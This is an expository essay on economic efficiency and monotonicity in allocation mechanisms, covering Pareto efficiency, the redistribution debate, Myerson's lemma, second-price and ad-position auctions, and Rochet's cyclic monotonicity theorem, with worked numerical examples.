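# Economic Efficiency and Monotonicity in the Design of Allocation Mechanisms

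## What does it mean for an allocation to be efficient?

An allocation mechanism is a rule that decides who gets a scarce resource and what each person pays for it. Auctions are a familiar example, and search engines use them to fill advertising slots. Towns use other mechanisms to hand out public housing and park permits. Economists who design these rules, in a field called mechanism design, usually want them to be efficient, which roughly means that the resource goes to whoever values it most. They also look for monotonicity, which roughly means that when some input to the rule rises, some output does not fall. Both terms have more than one exact definition.

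### The basic model

The model has a set of agents, who may be people or firms, and a set of possible allocations. If there is one item to give away, an allocation is a choice of which agent gets it. Agent i's value for an allocation a, written vᵢ(a), is the most money the agent would pay to bring a about. UBC's lecture slides *Quasilinear Mechanisms; Groves Mechanism* explain that at that price the agent would be indifferent between keeping the money and getting a.

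Only the agent knows this value, so the designer has to ask for it. Each agent submits a report, and the mechanism uses the reports to choose an allocation and a payment pᵢ for each agent i, which is negative if the agent receives money. The agent's utility is vᵢ(a) − pᵢ, so someone who values a painting at 10 and buys it for 6 gains 4. Economists call this quasilinear utility. It makes the strong assumption that a dollar does an agent the same amount of good regardless of the agent's wealth or what else the agent gets. Most auction theory relies on this assumption, and the main objection to the theory is directed at it.

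Agents may misreport their values. In an auction where the winner pays the winning bid, for example, a bidder who values the item at 10 can profit only by bidding less. Misreporting can lead to an inefficient allocation because the standard definition of efficiency uses agents' true values. If one bidder values the item at 10 and bids 6, while another values it at 7 and bids 6.50, the item goes to the second bidder, who values it less. In a truthful mechanism, reporting the true value is best for each agent whatever the others report, and designers achieve this by choosing suitable payments.

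### Pareto efficiency and total value

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose one item can go to Ana, who values it at 10, Ben, who values it at 7, or Cleo, who values it at 4, and no payments are possible. Giving the item to any of the three is Pareto efficient, because any change would take it away from the person who has it. Only throwing the item away is inefficient. Without money, then, Pareto efficiency rules out waste but doesn't determine which of the three should get the item.

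Now suppose they can pay each other. If Cleo has the item, Ana can offer 7 for it. Cleo gives up something worth 4 and gets 7, Ana pays 7 for something worth 10, and both are 3 better off. So leaving the item with Cleo is no longer Pareto efficient. Leaving it with Ben isn't either, because he and Ana would both gain from a sale at any price between 7 and 10. If Ana has it, no such deal exists, because she wants at least 10 and nobody else would pay more than 7. With payments, the only Pareto-efficient choice is the one with the largest total value.

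In *CS 6001*, a course on game theory and mechanism design, Nath calls an outcome with allocation a and payments pᵢ Pareto efficient if no other combination of allocation and payments, with total payments at least as large, leaves everyone at least as well off and someone better off. A theorem shows that an outcome is Pareto efficient exactly when a has the largest total value of any allocation.

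Suppose that a does not have the largest total value, so that some allocation b beats it by an amount δ. Switch to b, and charge each of the n agents a new payment

qᵢ = pᵢ + vᵢ(b) − vᵢ(a) − δ/n.

Every agent's utility rises by exactly δ/n. Total payments don't change, because the changes in value sum to δ and so do the n deductions of δ/n. The original outcome was therefore not Pareto efficient. In the example, Cleo initially holds the item and there are no payments. Moving the item to Ana raises total value by 6, so δ/n is 2. Ana pays 8, of which Cleo receives 6 and Ben 2, and each of the three is 2 better off.

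For the other half, suppose that some allocation b and payments qᵢ, with a total no smaller than before, leave nobody worse off and at least one agent better off. Add up the utilities:

Σvᵢ(b) − Σqᵢ > Σvᵢ(a) − Σpᵢ.

Rearranging gives Σvᵢ(b) − Σvᵢ(a) > Σqᵢ − Σpᵢ ≥ 0. So b has a larger total value than a, and a was not the best allocation.

The theorem would fail without the condition that total payments are fixed. If payments could shrink freely, a designer could improve on any outcome by handing out cash. Holding the total fixed amounts to counting the seller's receipts as somebody's gain. The UBC slides get the same result by treating the mechanism as one more agent. All Pareto-efficient outcomes then have the same allocation and differ only in who pays what.

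Whether an allocation is Pareto efficient can depend on whether the seller is counted. Narahari (2012), in *The Quasilinear Environment*, counts only the agents and allows no money to come in from outside. Pareto efficiency then requires both the largest total value and payments that sum to zero. If Ana wins the item and pays 7 to a seller who isn't counted, the three agents together have lost 7, and returning it to them would be an improvement. If the seller is counted, the 7 isn't lost. Auction theorists normally include the seller, and they use "efficient", without "Pareto" in front of it, to mean having the largest total value.

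Under this definition, payments do not affect efficiency. Giving Ana the item for free is as efficient as selling it to her for 9.99, although she would prefer the first and the seller the second. Feige (2024), in *Mechanism Design*, accordingly treats money as a tool for getting agents to cooperate in a good choice, and money does not change the social welfare function.

The same reasoning applies to choices other than sales. In an example from Narahari, two agents consider a public project that costs 50, which they would split equally. If one agent values the project at 20 and the other at 60, building it gives them net values of −5 and 35. The total is 30, so building is efficient, even though it leaves one agent worse off than doing nothing. The agent who gains 35 could pay the other 5 to make up the loss and still gain 30. If both agents value the project at only 20, the net total is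 −10, and it is efficient not to build.

Lawyers and economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Choi's *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* gives the example of a ban on dumping toxic waste in a lake. The ban is not a Pareto improvement, because the factory owner loses by it, but it may well be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. Any change that increases total value is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, but if some people lose by it, it is a Pareto improvement only when they are actually compensated.

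### Willingness to pay and wealth

The main objection to this is that willingness to pay depends on wealth. Suppose that Cleo is poor, and an extra dollar does her three times as much good as it does Ana. If Cleo's need for the item is 12 on a scale where Ana's is 10, Ana would offer 10 for it but Cleo would offer only 12/3 = 4. Giving the item to Ana maximizes total value in money, even though Cleo needs it more.

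Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, turned this into a formula in 1977. In his model a consumer facing price p buys A − Bλp + ε units of a good. Here ε is the person's need for it, with average zero, and λ is the worth to that person of an extra dollar, with average one. It is high for the poor. Need and income are independent of each other. Weitzman takes the ideal share to be what each person would buy if all incomes were equal, which is the average share plus ε. Equal rationing gives everybody the average share and so misses the ideal by ε. The market price p̄ gives each person what they ask for and misses by Bp̄(λ − 1), which is the part of demand that comes from wealth. Averaging the squared misses, the advantage of prices over rationing is

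V[ε] − B²p̄²V[λ],

where V is the variance. Prices do better when needs differ a lot. Rationing does better when incomes differ a lot, or when the good is dear. If needs have variance 4 and Bp̄ is 2, prices win while the variance of λ is below 1 and lose above it.

This measure is deliberately narrow. Weitzman ignores where the revenue goes, though he warns that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". He also admits that caring about how a single good is distributed overrides what consumers would choose for themselves.

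The standard reply is to give the item to the person willing to pay the most for it and redistribute money separately. Suppose Ana takes the item and pays Cleo 5. Ana is 5 better off. Each dollar counts triple for Cleo, so she gets 15 units of benefit from the cash, compared with 12 from the item. She prefers the money because she is willing to pay only 4 for the item. Choi recounts that Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell similarly argued that judges and legislators should choose legal rules for efficiency alone, because taxes and transfers are a systematically better way to redistribute.

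The formal backing comes from a result in public finance, the Atkinson-Stiglitz theorem of 1976. It assumes that people differ only in their ability to earn, and that their taste for goods does not depend on how much they work. Under these assumptions, a well-designed income tax can do all the redistribution worth doing. Heavy spending on health care, for example, is then only a sign of high income, which the government can tax directly. Distorting the health care market as well would misallocate care and gain nothing.

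The reply's weakest point is practical. Weitzman grants that some lump-sum transfer could always make everyone better off under market prices, but observes that the compensation is "practically never paid". Often the designer cannot pay it. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) point out in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* that a town that allocates public housing has little say over tax policy. The town also cannot simply ask who is in need, because if it offered better terms to people who expect low incomes, everyone would claim to expect low incomes.

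There is also a theoretical gap, because people differ in more than earning power. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, let them differ in tastes too, and give the planner an optimal income tax. They find that markets should still be left alone under three assumptions:

- Tastes do not affect how much good an extra dollar does, when goods sell at cost.
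- Society's concern for a person depends on earning ability and not on tastes.
- Tastes and earning ability are statistically independent.

The result fails if any one of these assumptions does not hold. Suppose everyone must keep some minimum spending for subsistence. A poor person with a great need for medicine then has to cut back on medicine, and an extra dollar helps that person unusually much, which violates the first assumption. The best policy in their model subsidises small purchases and taxes large ones. The subsidy leads some people to buy slightly too much, but they were nearly indifferent about the last unit, so the loss is small compared with the gain to people who were buying too little. If instead the buyers of a good tend to be high earners, which violates the third assumption, the planner should tax that good.

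Quasilinear utility guarantees the first assumption, so anyone who uses the basic model already accepts part of the reply. The paper's optimal policies come from a stylised economy with two levels of ability, where the less able earn nothing. They are therefore better evidence that the reply has exceptions than of how large those exceptions are.

Prices can still be the right tool. *Redistribution Through Markets* (2021) derives the best trade-off between efficiency and redistribution when people privately know both how much they value a good and how much a dollar is worth to them. In a 2023 paper, the same economists, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, find that a market allocation is best in many environments, perhaps most, even for a designer who cares a great deal about inequality. Free or rationed provision is better when a low willingness to pay is a strong sign of hardship, as it may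 be for expensive essentials, or when the designer can identify a needy group but cannot give it cash. Selling to the highest bidder is better when willingness to pay mostly reflects taste, or when the revenue can go to people in need.

Some critics go further and call efficiency itself biased towards the rich. Zachary Liscow's example, as Choi reports it, is a government that builds parks wherever residents would pay most for them. Choi answers that the rich also pay most of the taxes that fund the parks. That is a fair answer for public spending, but it does not help with legal rules, which, as Choi says, have no source of funds to point to. Nor does it help with the single item, unless the proceeds go to somebody like Cleo.

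The definition is harder to apply when willingness to pay depends on who already owns the good. Choi uses an example from the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy in which two people are stranded in a desert with one life-saving glass of water. Whoever holds the water would not sell it at any price, so a test based on willingness to pay leaves it with that person. Assuming quasilinear utility excludes such cases, which is reasonable when the stakes are small relative to people's wealth, but much less so for housing or medical care.

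### Monotonicity

Several conditions are called "monotonicity". Each requires that when a particular input of the rule rises and the other inputs stay the same, a particular output does not fall. Efficiency is judged for one outcome, given the agents' values, whereas monotonicity compares what the same rule does in two different situations, so it can't be checked by looking at a single allocation.

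In an auction, the input is an agent's reported value and the output is what that agent receives. For example, if Ben wins with a report of 7, he must also win with a report of 8. In a cooperative game, groups of players can make binding agreements, and "efficiency" usually means only that the players share out everything they jointly earn. The input is what a group can earn, or how much a player adds to a group's earnings, and the output is the player's payoff. In a mediated game, players may let a reliable third party act for them. The relevant condition there concerns auctions of ranked positions, such as advertising slots, where the input is the bids and the output is the price of each position.

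## Why must an efficient rule be monotone when each agent has a single value?

In the simplest mechanisms, one number describes everything an agent wants, such as Ana's value of 10 for the item. Goldner (2023), in *Myerson's Lemma*, calls these settings single-parameter environments and lists examples beyond the sale of one item. A seller may have several identical items and buyers who want one each. A search engine may sell advertising positions, where better positions bring more clicks and each advertiser has one value per click.

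In all of these cases, let v be the agent's value per unit and x the amount it receives, so its utility is vx − p. With a single item, x is 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else. In an advertising auction, x is the number of clicks. Let x(v) be the amount the agent receives when it reports v and the others' reports stay fixed. The allocation rule is monotone if x(v) never falls as v rises.

### The efficient rule is monotone

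Pick one agent and hold everyone else's reports fixed. Suppose that when this agent reports v, the efficient rule gives it the amount x and gives the others an allocation worth W to them in total. When the agent reports v′ instead, the rule gives it x′ and the others an allocation worth W′.

The efficient rule picks the allocation with the largest total value according to the reports. When the agent reports v, the rule picks the first allocation over the second, so

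vx + W ≥ vx′ + W′.

When the agent reports v′, the rule picks the second over the first, so

v′x′ + W′ ≥ v′x + W.

Add the two inequalities. W and W′ appear on both sides and cancel, and what remains rearranges to

(v′ − v)(x′ − x) ≥ 0.

If v′ is larger than v, then x′ can't be smaller than x. This holds for any set of possible allocations and any way of breaking ties.

Suppose Ben competes with Ana (10) and Cleo (4). When he reports 7, Ana gets the item, so x is 0 and W is 10. When he reports 12, he gets it, so x′ is 1 and W′ is 0. The first inequality is then 10 ≥ 7 and the second is 12 ≥ 10. Adding them gives 22 ≥ 17, and the gap of 5 equals (12 − 7)(1 − 0).

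The proof assumes that one agent's report does not change another agent's value. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) distinguishes two reasons why a seller may not know a bidder's value. The bidder may have private tastes, or private information about the item's quality that would lead the others to revise their own values if they learned it. Suppose Ana values a painting at 10 and Ben, a dealer, values it at 9.5. Ana has it examined, and good news about its authenticity adds 1 to her value and 2 to Ben's. Ben is then the efficient owner, at 11.5 against 11, so Ana loses the painting because her own information improved. The efficient rule is monotone when each agent's value depends only on its own tastes, the usual starting point in auction theory.

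### Myerson's lemma

An allocation rule is implementable if some payments turn it into a truthful mechanism. It seems hard to check this directly, since one would have to search through all possible payments. Myerson's lemma replaces the search with a simple test:

- A rule is implementable if and only if it is monotone.
- The payments are then fixed, up to a constant: p(v) = p(0) + v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z)dz.

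Here p(0) is what the agent pays if it reports zero. It may depend on the others' reports but not on the agent's own, and designers usually set it to zero.

To prove the first half, suppose that some payments do make truth-telling best. An agent whose true value is v must not gain by reporting v′, and an agent whose true value is v′ must not gain by reporting v:

v·x(v) − p(v) ≥ v·x(v′) − p(v′)

v′·x(v′) − p(v′) ≥ v′·x(v) − p(v).

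Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments, just as W and W′ canceled before, and leaves (v′ − v)(x(v′) − x(v)) ≥ 0. So the rule must be monotone.

The same two inequalities also determine the payments. Take v′ larger than v and solve each one for the difference in payments:

v·[x(v′) − x(v)] ≤ p(v′) − p(v) ≤ v′·[x(v′) − x(v)].

When a higher report brings the agent extra units, the extra charge per unit must lie between the two reports. We can divide the range from 0 to v into short steps of length d and add up the bounds for all of them. The total of the upper bounds exceeds the total of the lower bounds by at most d·[x(v) − x(0)], which approaches zero as the steps get shorter, so only one total payment is possible. It charges the agent, for each unit, the lowest report at which the agent would receive it, and the sum equals v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z)dz. Lecture notes such as Goldner's often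 take a derivative at this point, but the argument by steps also covers rules that jump, including the sale of a single item, where the allocation changes only by a jump.

For the second half, suppose that the rule is monotone and the payments follow the formula. An agent with true value v who reports r gets, apart from the constant,

v·x(r) − r·x(r) + ∫₀ʳ x(z)dz.

If it reports the truth, it gets ∫₀ᵛ x(z)dz. When r is above v, the loss from lying is

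(r − v)·x(r) − ∫ᵥʳ x(z)dz.

When an agent with value v reports r above v, the loss from misreporting is (r − v)·x(r) − ∫ᵥʳ x(z)dz, which can't be negative because x(z) is at most x(r) between v and r. When r is below v, the loss is ∫ᵣᵛ x(z)dz − (v − r)·x(r), which also can't be negative, because x(z) is at least x(r) between r and v. So the agent never gains by misreporting.

*Myerson's Payment Characterization* (Brown University, 2025) illustrates the payment formula by plotting the amount an agent receives against its report. The product v·x(v) is the area of a rectangle. The agent keeps the area under the curve as utility and pays the rest of the rectangle, which lies to the left of the curve. When p(0) = 0, a truthful agent's utility is never negative, so it never loses by taking part.

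Myerson required only that truth-telling be best on average when the other bidders are also truthful, and his monotonicity condition concerns a bidder's overall chance of winning. In *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, Archer and Tardos prove the version given here, in which truth-telling is best whatever the others report. Their agents bear costs instead of receiving benefits, so in their theorem the amount of work an agent gets must not increase as its reported cost rises.

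### The second-price auction

With the lemma's payments, the efficient rule becomes an auction. The item goes to the agent with the highest report. For any agent, let B be the highest report among its rivals. As the agent's report rises, its allocation x jumps from 0 to 1 at B. If it wins with a report of v, the area under x up to v is v − B, so it pays v − (v − B) = B. The losers pay nothing. Ana wins the item with her report of 10 and pays Ben's 7.

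Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* proposed this auction in 1961, two decades before Myerson's paper, and argued directly for bidding one's true value. Bidding below that value doesn't change the price a bidder would pay, and only risks missing a profitable purchase. Bidding above it adds only the chance of winning at a price higher than the item is worth to the bidder. Vickrey thought the auction would also save bidders effort, since they wouldn't have to estimate others' bids.

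He also concluded that charging the third-highest bid would not be better still, because bidders would bid more than their values. If Ana bids 10 and Cleo bids 4, Ben, who values the item at 7, could bid 11, win, and pay only 4. The lemma also rules out this auction. The third-price auction gives the item to the same person as the second-price auction, so it would have to charge the same price to be truthful.

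When several identical items are for sale and each buyer wants one, the efficient rule gives them to the buyers with the highest reports. Each winner's allocation curve jumps at the highest losing report, so every winner pays that amount. With two items and our three agents, Ana and Ben each pay 4.

An auction can be efficient without being truthful. Suppose two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, and the winner pays its own bid. Vickrey's analysis implies that each should bid half its value, so the bidder with the higher value still wins. The higher value averages 66⅔, so the seller collects 33⅓ on average. A second-price auction collects the lower value, which also averages 33⅓. The averages match because, as Myerson showed, the seller's expected revenue depends only on who gets the item in each case and on each bidder's expected payoff at the lowest possible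 value.

### An auction of two advertising positions

Suppose a search page has two ad positions. The top one gets 2 clicks and the lower one gets 1. Three advertisers value a click at 12, 10 and 8.

The efficient order ranks advertisers by value. Putting the advertiser with value 12 on top and the one with value 10 below gives a total value of 2·12 + 1·10 = 34. Swapping them gives 2·10 + 1·12 = 32, and replacing either with the third advertiser also lowers the total.

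When its rivals report 10 and 8, the first advertiser gets no clicks if it reports below 8, 1 click between 8 and 10, and 2 clicks above 10. The area under this curve up to 12 is 1·2 + 2·2 = 6. Its 2 clicks are worth 24 to it, so it pays 24 − 6 = 18.

The second advertiser faces rivals at 12 and 8. It gets nothing if it reports below 8, 1 click between 8 and 12, and 2 clicks above 12. The area under its allocation curve up to its report of 10 is 2. Its click is worth 10, so it pays 10 − 2 = 8. The third advertiser gets nothing and pays nothing. The top position therefore sells for 9 per click, or 18 in total, and the lower one for 8 per click.

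Aggarwal, Goel and Motwani (2006), in *Truthful Auctions for Pricing Search Keywords*, explain such prices click by click. The first advertiser would have received one click even in the lower position, and it pays 8 for that click, as it would have there. For the additional click it pays 10, the lowest report that would have kept it on top. The total of 18 equals the harm the first advertiser does to the other two, whose clicks would have been worth 2·10 + 1·8 = 28 without it and are worth 10 with it. The VCG mechanism charges this harm in much more general settings.

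No advertiser can gain by lying:

| Advertiser | Utility if truthful | Lie | Clicks | Payment | Utility after lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 12 | 24 − 18 = 6 | Reports 9 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Value 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Reports 13 | 2 | 8 + 12 = 20 | 0 |
| Value 8 | 0 | Reports 11 | 1 | 10 | −2 |

Google's search auction, introduced in 2002, instead charged each advertiser the next advertiser's bid for every click. With these reports, the top advertiser would pay 20 instead of 18. Since the order is the same but the payment is different, the lemma implies that this auction is not truthful. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) gives an example with two positions that bring 200 and 199 clicks an hour, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If all bid truthfully, the $10 advertiser gains $1,200 an hour. If it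 bids $3, it drops to the second position and loses one click an hour, but its gain rises to $1,592.

Varian and Harris, who both worked at Google, recall in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (2014) that the company seriously considered switching to truthful payments in the summer of 2002. Google shelved the idea because the existing auction was growing fast and took up the engineers' time, the new one was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise the bids they were used to. In late 2012, it adopted something close to the truthful auction for the ads it places on other web pages based on the pages' text.

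### Monotone rules that are not efficient

The lemma doesn't involve efficiency, and many monotone rules are inefficient. The inequality (v′ − v)(x′ − x) ≥ 0 compares two reports by one agent, so monotonicity alone doesn't restrict how one agent's amount compares with another's. Varian and Harris derive a similar-looking inequality that compares two advertisers. If every advertiser prefers its own position at its own price to any other position at that position's price, then (vₛ − vₜ)(xₛ − xₜ) ≥ 0 for any two advertisers s and t. The advertiser with the higher value gets at least as many clicks, so the order is efficient.

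Suppose the seller sets a reserve price of 15, the lowest price it will accept. An agent gets the item only if its report is the highest and at least 15, so its curve still jumps once from 0 to 1. The rule is monotone, and the winner pays the larger of 15 and the highest rival report. But Ana, Ben and Cleo report 10, 7 and 4, so nobody gets the item, and the value of 10 that Ana would get from it is lost.

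Sellers can earn more by setting a reserve price. Myerson considers a seller who has no use for the item and faces one buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Efficiency requires that the buyer always get the item, so x is 1 at every report, the lemma's payment is v − v = 0, and the seller earns nothing. With a reserve price of 50, the item sells half the time and brings in 25 on average. But a buyer who values the item below 50 doesn't get it, which wastes 12.5 of value on average. With two such bidders, a reserve of 50 raises expected revenue from about 33 to about 42, and the item stays unsold a quarter of the time.

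A seller who wants to maximize revenue may sell to a bidder who doesn't have the highest value. In Myerson's model, if a bidder's value v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to b, the seller should score each bidder by 2v − b and sell to the one with the highest score, provided it is positive. Suppose the first bidder's value can be up to 100 and is 60, while the second's can be up to 60 and is 50. The first scores 20 and the second scores 40, so the second wins and pays 40, the lowest report that would have tied the first bidder's score. The rule is monotone because each bidder's score rises with its own report. Favoring the second bidder discourages the first from understating a high value.

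A fixed priority order is simpler still. A town might keep a list with Cleo at the top and give her the item whatever anyone reports. Her curve is flat at 1 and everyone else's is flat at 0. Flat curves never fall, so the rule is monotone, and by the lemma every payment is zero. Because the outcome doesn't depend on reports, nobody has a reason to lie, but Cleo gets the item even though she values it at only 4 and Ana values it at 10.

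### A rule that no payment can rescue

Goldner's *Mechanism Design Basics* (2023) gives a simple example of a rule that is not monotone, which awards the item to the second-highest bidder. Among our three agents, that is Ben. He loses if he reports less than 4, wins if he reports between 4 and 10, and loses again if he reports more than 10, so his curve rises and then falls.

Suppose Ben pays w when he reports 7 and wins, and l when he reports 12 and loses. If his true value is 7, he must not prefer to report 12, so 7 − w ≥ −l, or w − l ≤ 7. If his true value is 12, he must not prefer to report 7, so −l ≥ 12 − w, or w − l ≥ 12. No payments satisfy both conditions.

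Suppose the item goes to the buyer with the second-highest report, who pays the next report below their own. If everyone is truthful, Ben wins and pays 4, and Ana gets nothing. If Ana reports 6 instead of 10, she comes second behind Ben's 7, gets the item for 4, and gains 6. Ben then has a reason to report less than Ana, so buyers with high values keep trying to report slightly less than one another.

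Sensible procedures can also fail to be monotone. Archer and Tardos study how to assign jobs to machines that belong to different owners, where only the owner knows how fast a machine is. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Finding the best schedule is computationally intractable, so computer scientists use approximations. A standard greedy method never takes more than twice the best possible time, and other methods can come as close to the best as desired. But these methods aren't guaranteed to be monotone, so an owner who reports a slower machine, and therefore a higher cost per unit of work, may be given more work. When that happens, no payments can make the owners truthful. Archer and Tardos constructed a randomised monotone method that guarantees a finishing time within three times the best.

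## What does monotonicity become when agents value many different outcomes?

When one number describes what an agent wants, everything the agent could receive lies on a scale from less to more. Different items, such as a lamp and a desk, have no such scale. Suppose both are for sale, and Ana changes her report while Ben's stays the same.

| Bundle | Ana, old report | Ana, new report | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
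| Lamp | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Desk | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Both | 16 | 17 | 9 |

Under the old report, the efficient rule gives Ana both items, for a total value of 16. Giving her the desk and Ben the lamp would yield only 15. Under the new report, Ana values every bundle at least as much as before, but the efficient rule now gives the lamp to Ben because the split is worth 12 + 7 = 19, compared with 17 if she keeps both.

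Requiring that a higher report never bring an agent less would therefore rule out the efficient rule. The requirement also would not apply if Ana's new report moved her from the desk to the lamp. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) note in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* that bundles are only partially ordered. Both items together are more than the lamp, but the lamp is neither more nor less than the desk.

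Ana lost the lamp because of the differences between her values. In her old report, adding the lamp to the desk was worth 8 to her, more than the 7 it was worth to Ben. In her new report, it was worth only 5.

### Weak monotonicity

Fix the other agents' reports, and suppose that an agent gets outcome a when it reports v and outcome b when it reports v′. The rule is weakly monotone if, for every such pair of reports,

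v′(b) − v′(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

If a change in one agent's report changes the outcome from a to b, the agent's reported value for b minus its reported value for a must not fall. When the agent has a single value v per unit, its value for an outcome is v times the amount x it receives, and the condition reduces to (v′ − v)(x′ − x) ≥ 0, where primes mark the new report and amount.

The efficient rule satisfies this by the same argument as for single values. Let W(a) be the total value that the other agents report for outcome a. The rule picks a over b under v, and b over a under v′, so

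v′(b) − v′(a) ≥ W(a) − W(b) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

In outcome a, Ana gets both items and Ben gets nothing. In outcome b, Ana gets the desk and Ben gets the lamp. So W(a) − W(b) = −7, and the chain is −5 ≥ −7 ≥ −8.

Every truthful mechanism must satisfy weak monotonicity, whether or not it is efficient. The payment p(a) for an outcome a can't depend on which report led to it, because otherwise the agent would always send the cheaper report. If truth-telling is best for both valuations, then p(b) − p(a) replaces W(a) − W(b) in the chain, and weak monotonicity follows.

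This makes it easy to reject some attractive rules. John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off person suggests maximizing the lowest value anyone receives. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in a supplement to their paper, test this rule on two agents who get one item each. Agent 1 values item a at 4 and item b at 10, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 2. The rule gives a to agent 1, because the lower of the two values is then 2 instead of 1. If agent 1's values fall to 0.5 and 2, the rule gives it b, because the lower value is then 1 instead of 0.5. Agent 1 therefore switches from a to b even though its extra value for b has dropped from 6 to 1.5. No prices can make both reports truthful, because b would have to cost at least 6 more than a and also at most 1.5 more.

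### A case where every pair passes

Weak monotonicity compares reports two at a time, and that isn't always enough. Suppose an agent has one of three possible valuations, which economists call types, and a rule gives each type a different outcome.

| Type | Gets | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Each type values its own outcome at 0, the next type's at 1 and the previous type's at −1, with type 1 following type 3. Types 1 and 2, whose own outcomes are A and B, both value B at 1 more than A, so weak monotonicity requires 1 ≥ 1, which is true. The other two pairs work the same way.

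But no payments make this rule truthful. Type 1 will claim to be type 2 unless B costs at least 1 more than A. Type 2 will claim to be type 3 unless C costs at least 1 more than B, and type 3 will claim to be type 1 unless A costs at least 1 more than C. Together, these conditions require A to cost at least 3 more than itself, which is impossible. With only types 1 and 2, charging 0 for A and 1 for B would leave both willing to tell the truth.

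The negative values aren't essential. Bikhchandani and colleagues use three types who value three outcomes at (0, 55, 70), (0, 60, 85) and (0, 40, 75), and again give the first type the first outcome, the second type the second and the third type the third. If the first outcome is free, the second must cost at least 55 and the third at least 25 more, or at least 80. The third type values its outcome at only 75, so it would claim to be the first.

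### Rochet's theorem

Jean-Charles Rochet found the condition that closes this gap in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). A rule is cyclically monotone if, for every finite list of reports v₁, …, vₖ that lead to outcomes a₁, …, aₖ,

v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂) + … + vₖ(aₖ) ≥ v₁(a₂) + v₂(a₃) + … + vₖ(a₁).

Suppose the k reports belong to k people sitting in a circle, each holding the outcome that the rule assigns to their report. If everyone takes the next person's outcome, total value must not rise. With k = 2, this is weak monotonicity. The example with three types violates the condition because everyone holds an outcome worth 0 to them and would receive one worth 1, so total value would rise from 0 to 3.

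Rochet's theorem states that a rule is implementable if and only if it is cyclically monotone. Its only assumption about preferences is that utility is quasilinear. In a later survey, *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024), he describes implementable rules as free of envy, meaning that if the types were separate people, nobody would prefer another person's outcome at that person's price.

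The efficient rule satisfies cyclic monotonicity on any set of valuations. For each report vₖ in the list, it chooses an outcome aₖ that maximizes vₖ(a) + W(a), where W(a) is the other agents' total value for a. This sum is therefore at least as large at aₖ as at the next outcome in the list. Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels the W terms and leaves cyclic monotonicity.

One direction of the theorem has a similar proof. If truth-telling is best, each type in a cycle weakly prefers its own outcome and price to those of the next type. Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels the payments.

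For the other half, we need to construct payments. Draw a graph with a node for each possible report, and an arrow from every report s to every other report t. Let the arrow's length be the amount by which type t values its own outcome above s's outcome:

ℓ(s, t) = vₜ(aₜ) − vₜ(aₛ).

Type t is willing to tell the truth instead of reporting s exactly when pₜ ≤ pₛ + ℓ(s, t). We can choose any report as a starting point and set pₜ to the length of the shortest path from there to t. One way to reach t is to take the shortest path to s and then the arrow from s to t, so the shortest path to t is no longer than that. The inequality therefore holds for every pair s and t.

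The only obstacle is that a shortest path may not exist. If some cycle has negative total length, going around it repeatedly makes the path as short as one likes. Cyclic monotonicity rules out such cycles. With infinitely many reports there may still be no shortest path, but the greatest lower bound on path lengths can be used instead. It is finite because any path to t, followed by the arrow back to the start, forms a cycle of nonnegative length.

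Ana's two reports from the first table illustrate this once we add a third possible valuation, in which she values the lamp, the desk or both at 1. When she reports this low valuation, Ben gets everything and she pays 0. The arrow from the low report to the old report has length 16, her old value for both items, and the arrow to the new report has length 12, her new value for the desk. The path to the new report through the old one is shorter. The arrow from old to new has length 12 − 17 = −5, so this path has length 16 − 5 = 11. The shortest paths give Ana's payments, 16 for both items and 11 for the desk. Under the new valuation she gains 12 − 11 = 1 from the desk and would gain 17 − 16 = 1 from reporting the old valuation, so she has no reason to lie.

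These are the highest payments that keep Ana truthful if she pays nothing when she receives nothing. Running the paths in the opposite direction gives the lowest payments, 6 for both items and 1 for the desk. The range is wide because Ana has only three possible valuations. If the set of possible valuations is connected, so that a chain of straight segments inside the set joins any two of them, the allocation rule determines the payments up to a constant, as in Myerson's lemma.

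A computer can quickly check a short list of possible reports for negative cycles. Showing that a rule has none is much harder when there are infinitely many possible reports. Even ten reports form only 45 pairs but more than a million cycles, so economists and computer scientists have looked for conditions under which checking pairs is enough.

### When checking pairs is enough

The three types in the counterexample are isolated points. Suppose the agent could also have a valuation in between, such as the average of the three, which assigns 0 to every outcome. If the rule gives A to this average type, that type conflicts with type 3, who gets C. Type 3 values C at 1 less than A, while the average type values them equally, so weak monotonicity fails. If the average type gets B, it conflicts with type 1 in the same way, and if it gets C, it conflicts with type 2. With this one valuation added,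 checking pairs of types is enough to find the problem.

A set of valuations is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The set of all valuations in which a larger bundle is worth at least as much as a smaller one is convex, because averaging preserves that ranking. The set of valuations in which a bidder wants only one item is not convex, because averaging the valuations of a bidder who wants only the lamp and one who wants only the desk gives a valuation in which both items have value.

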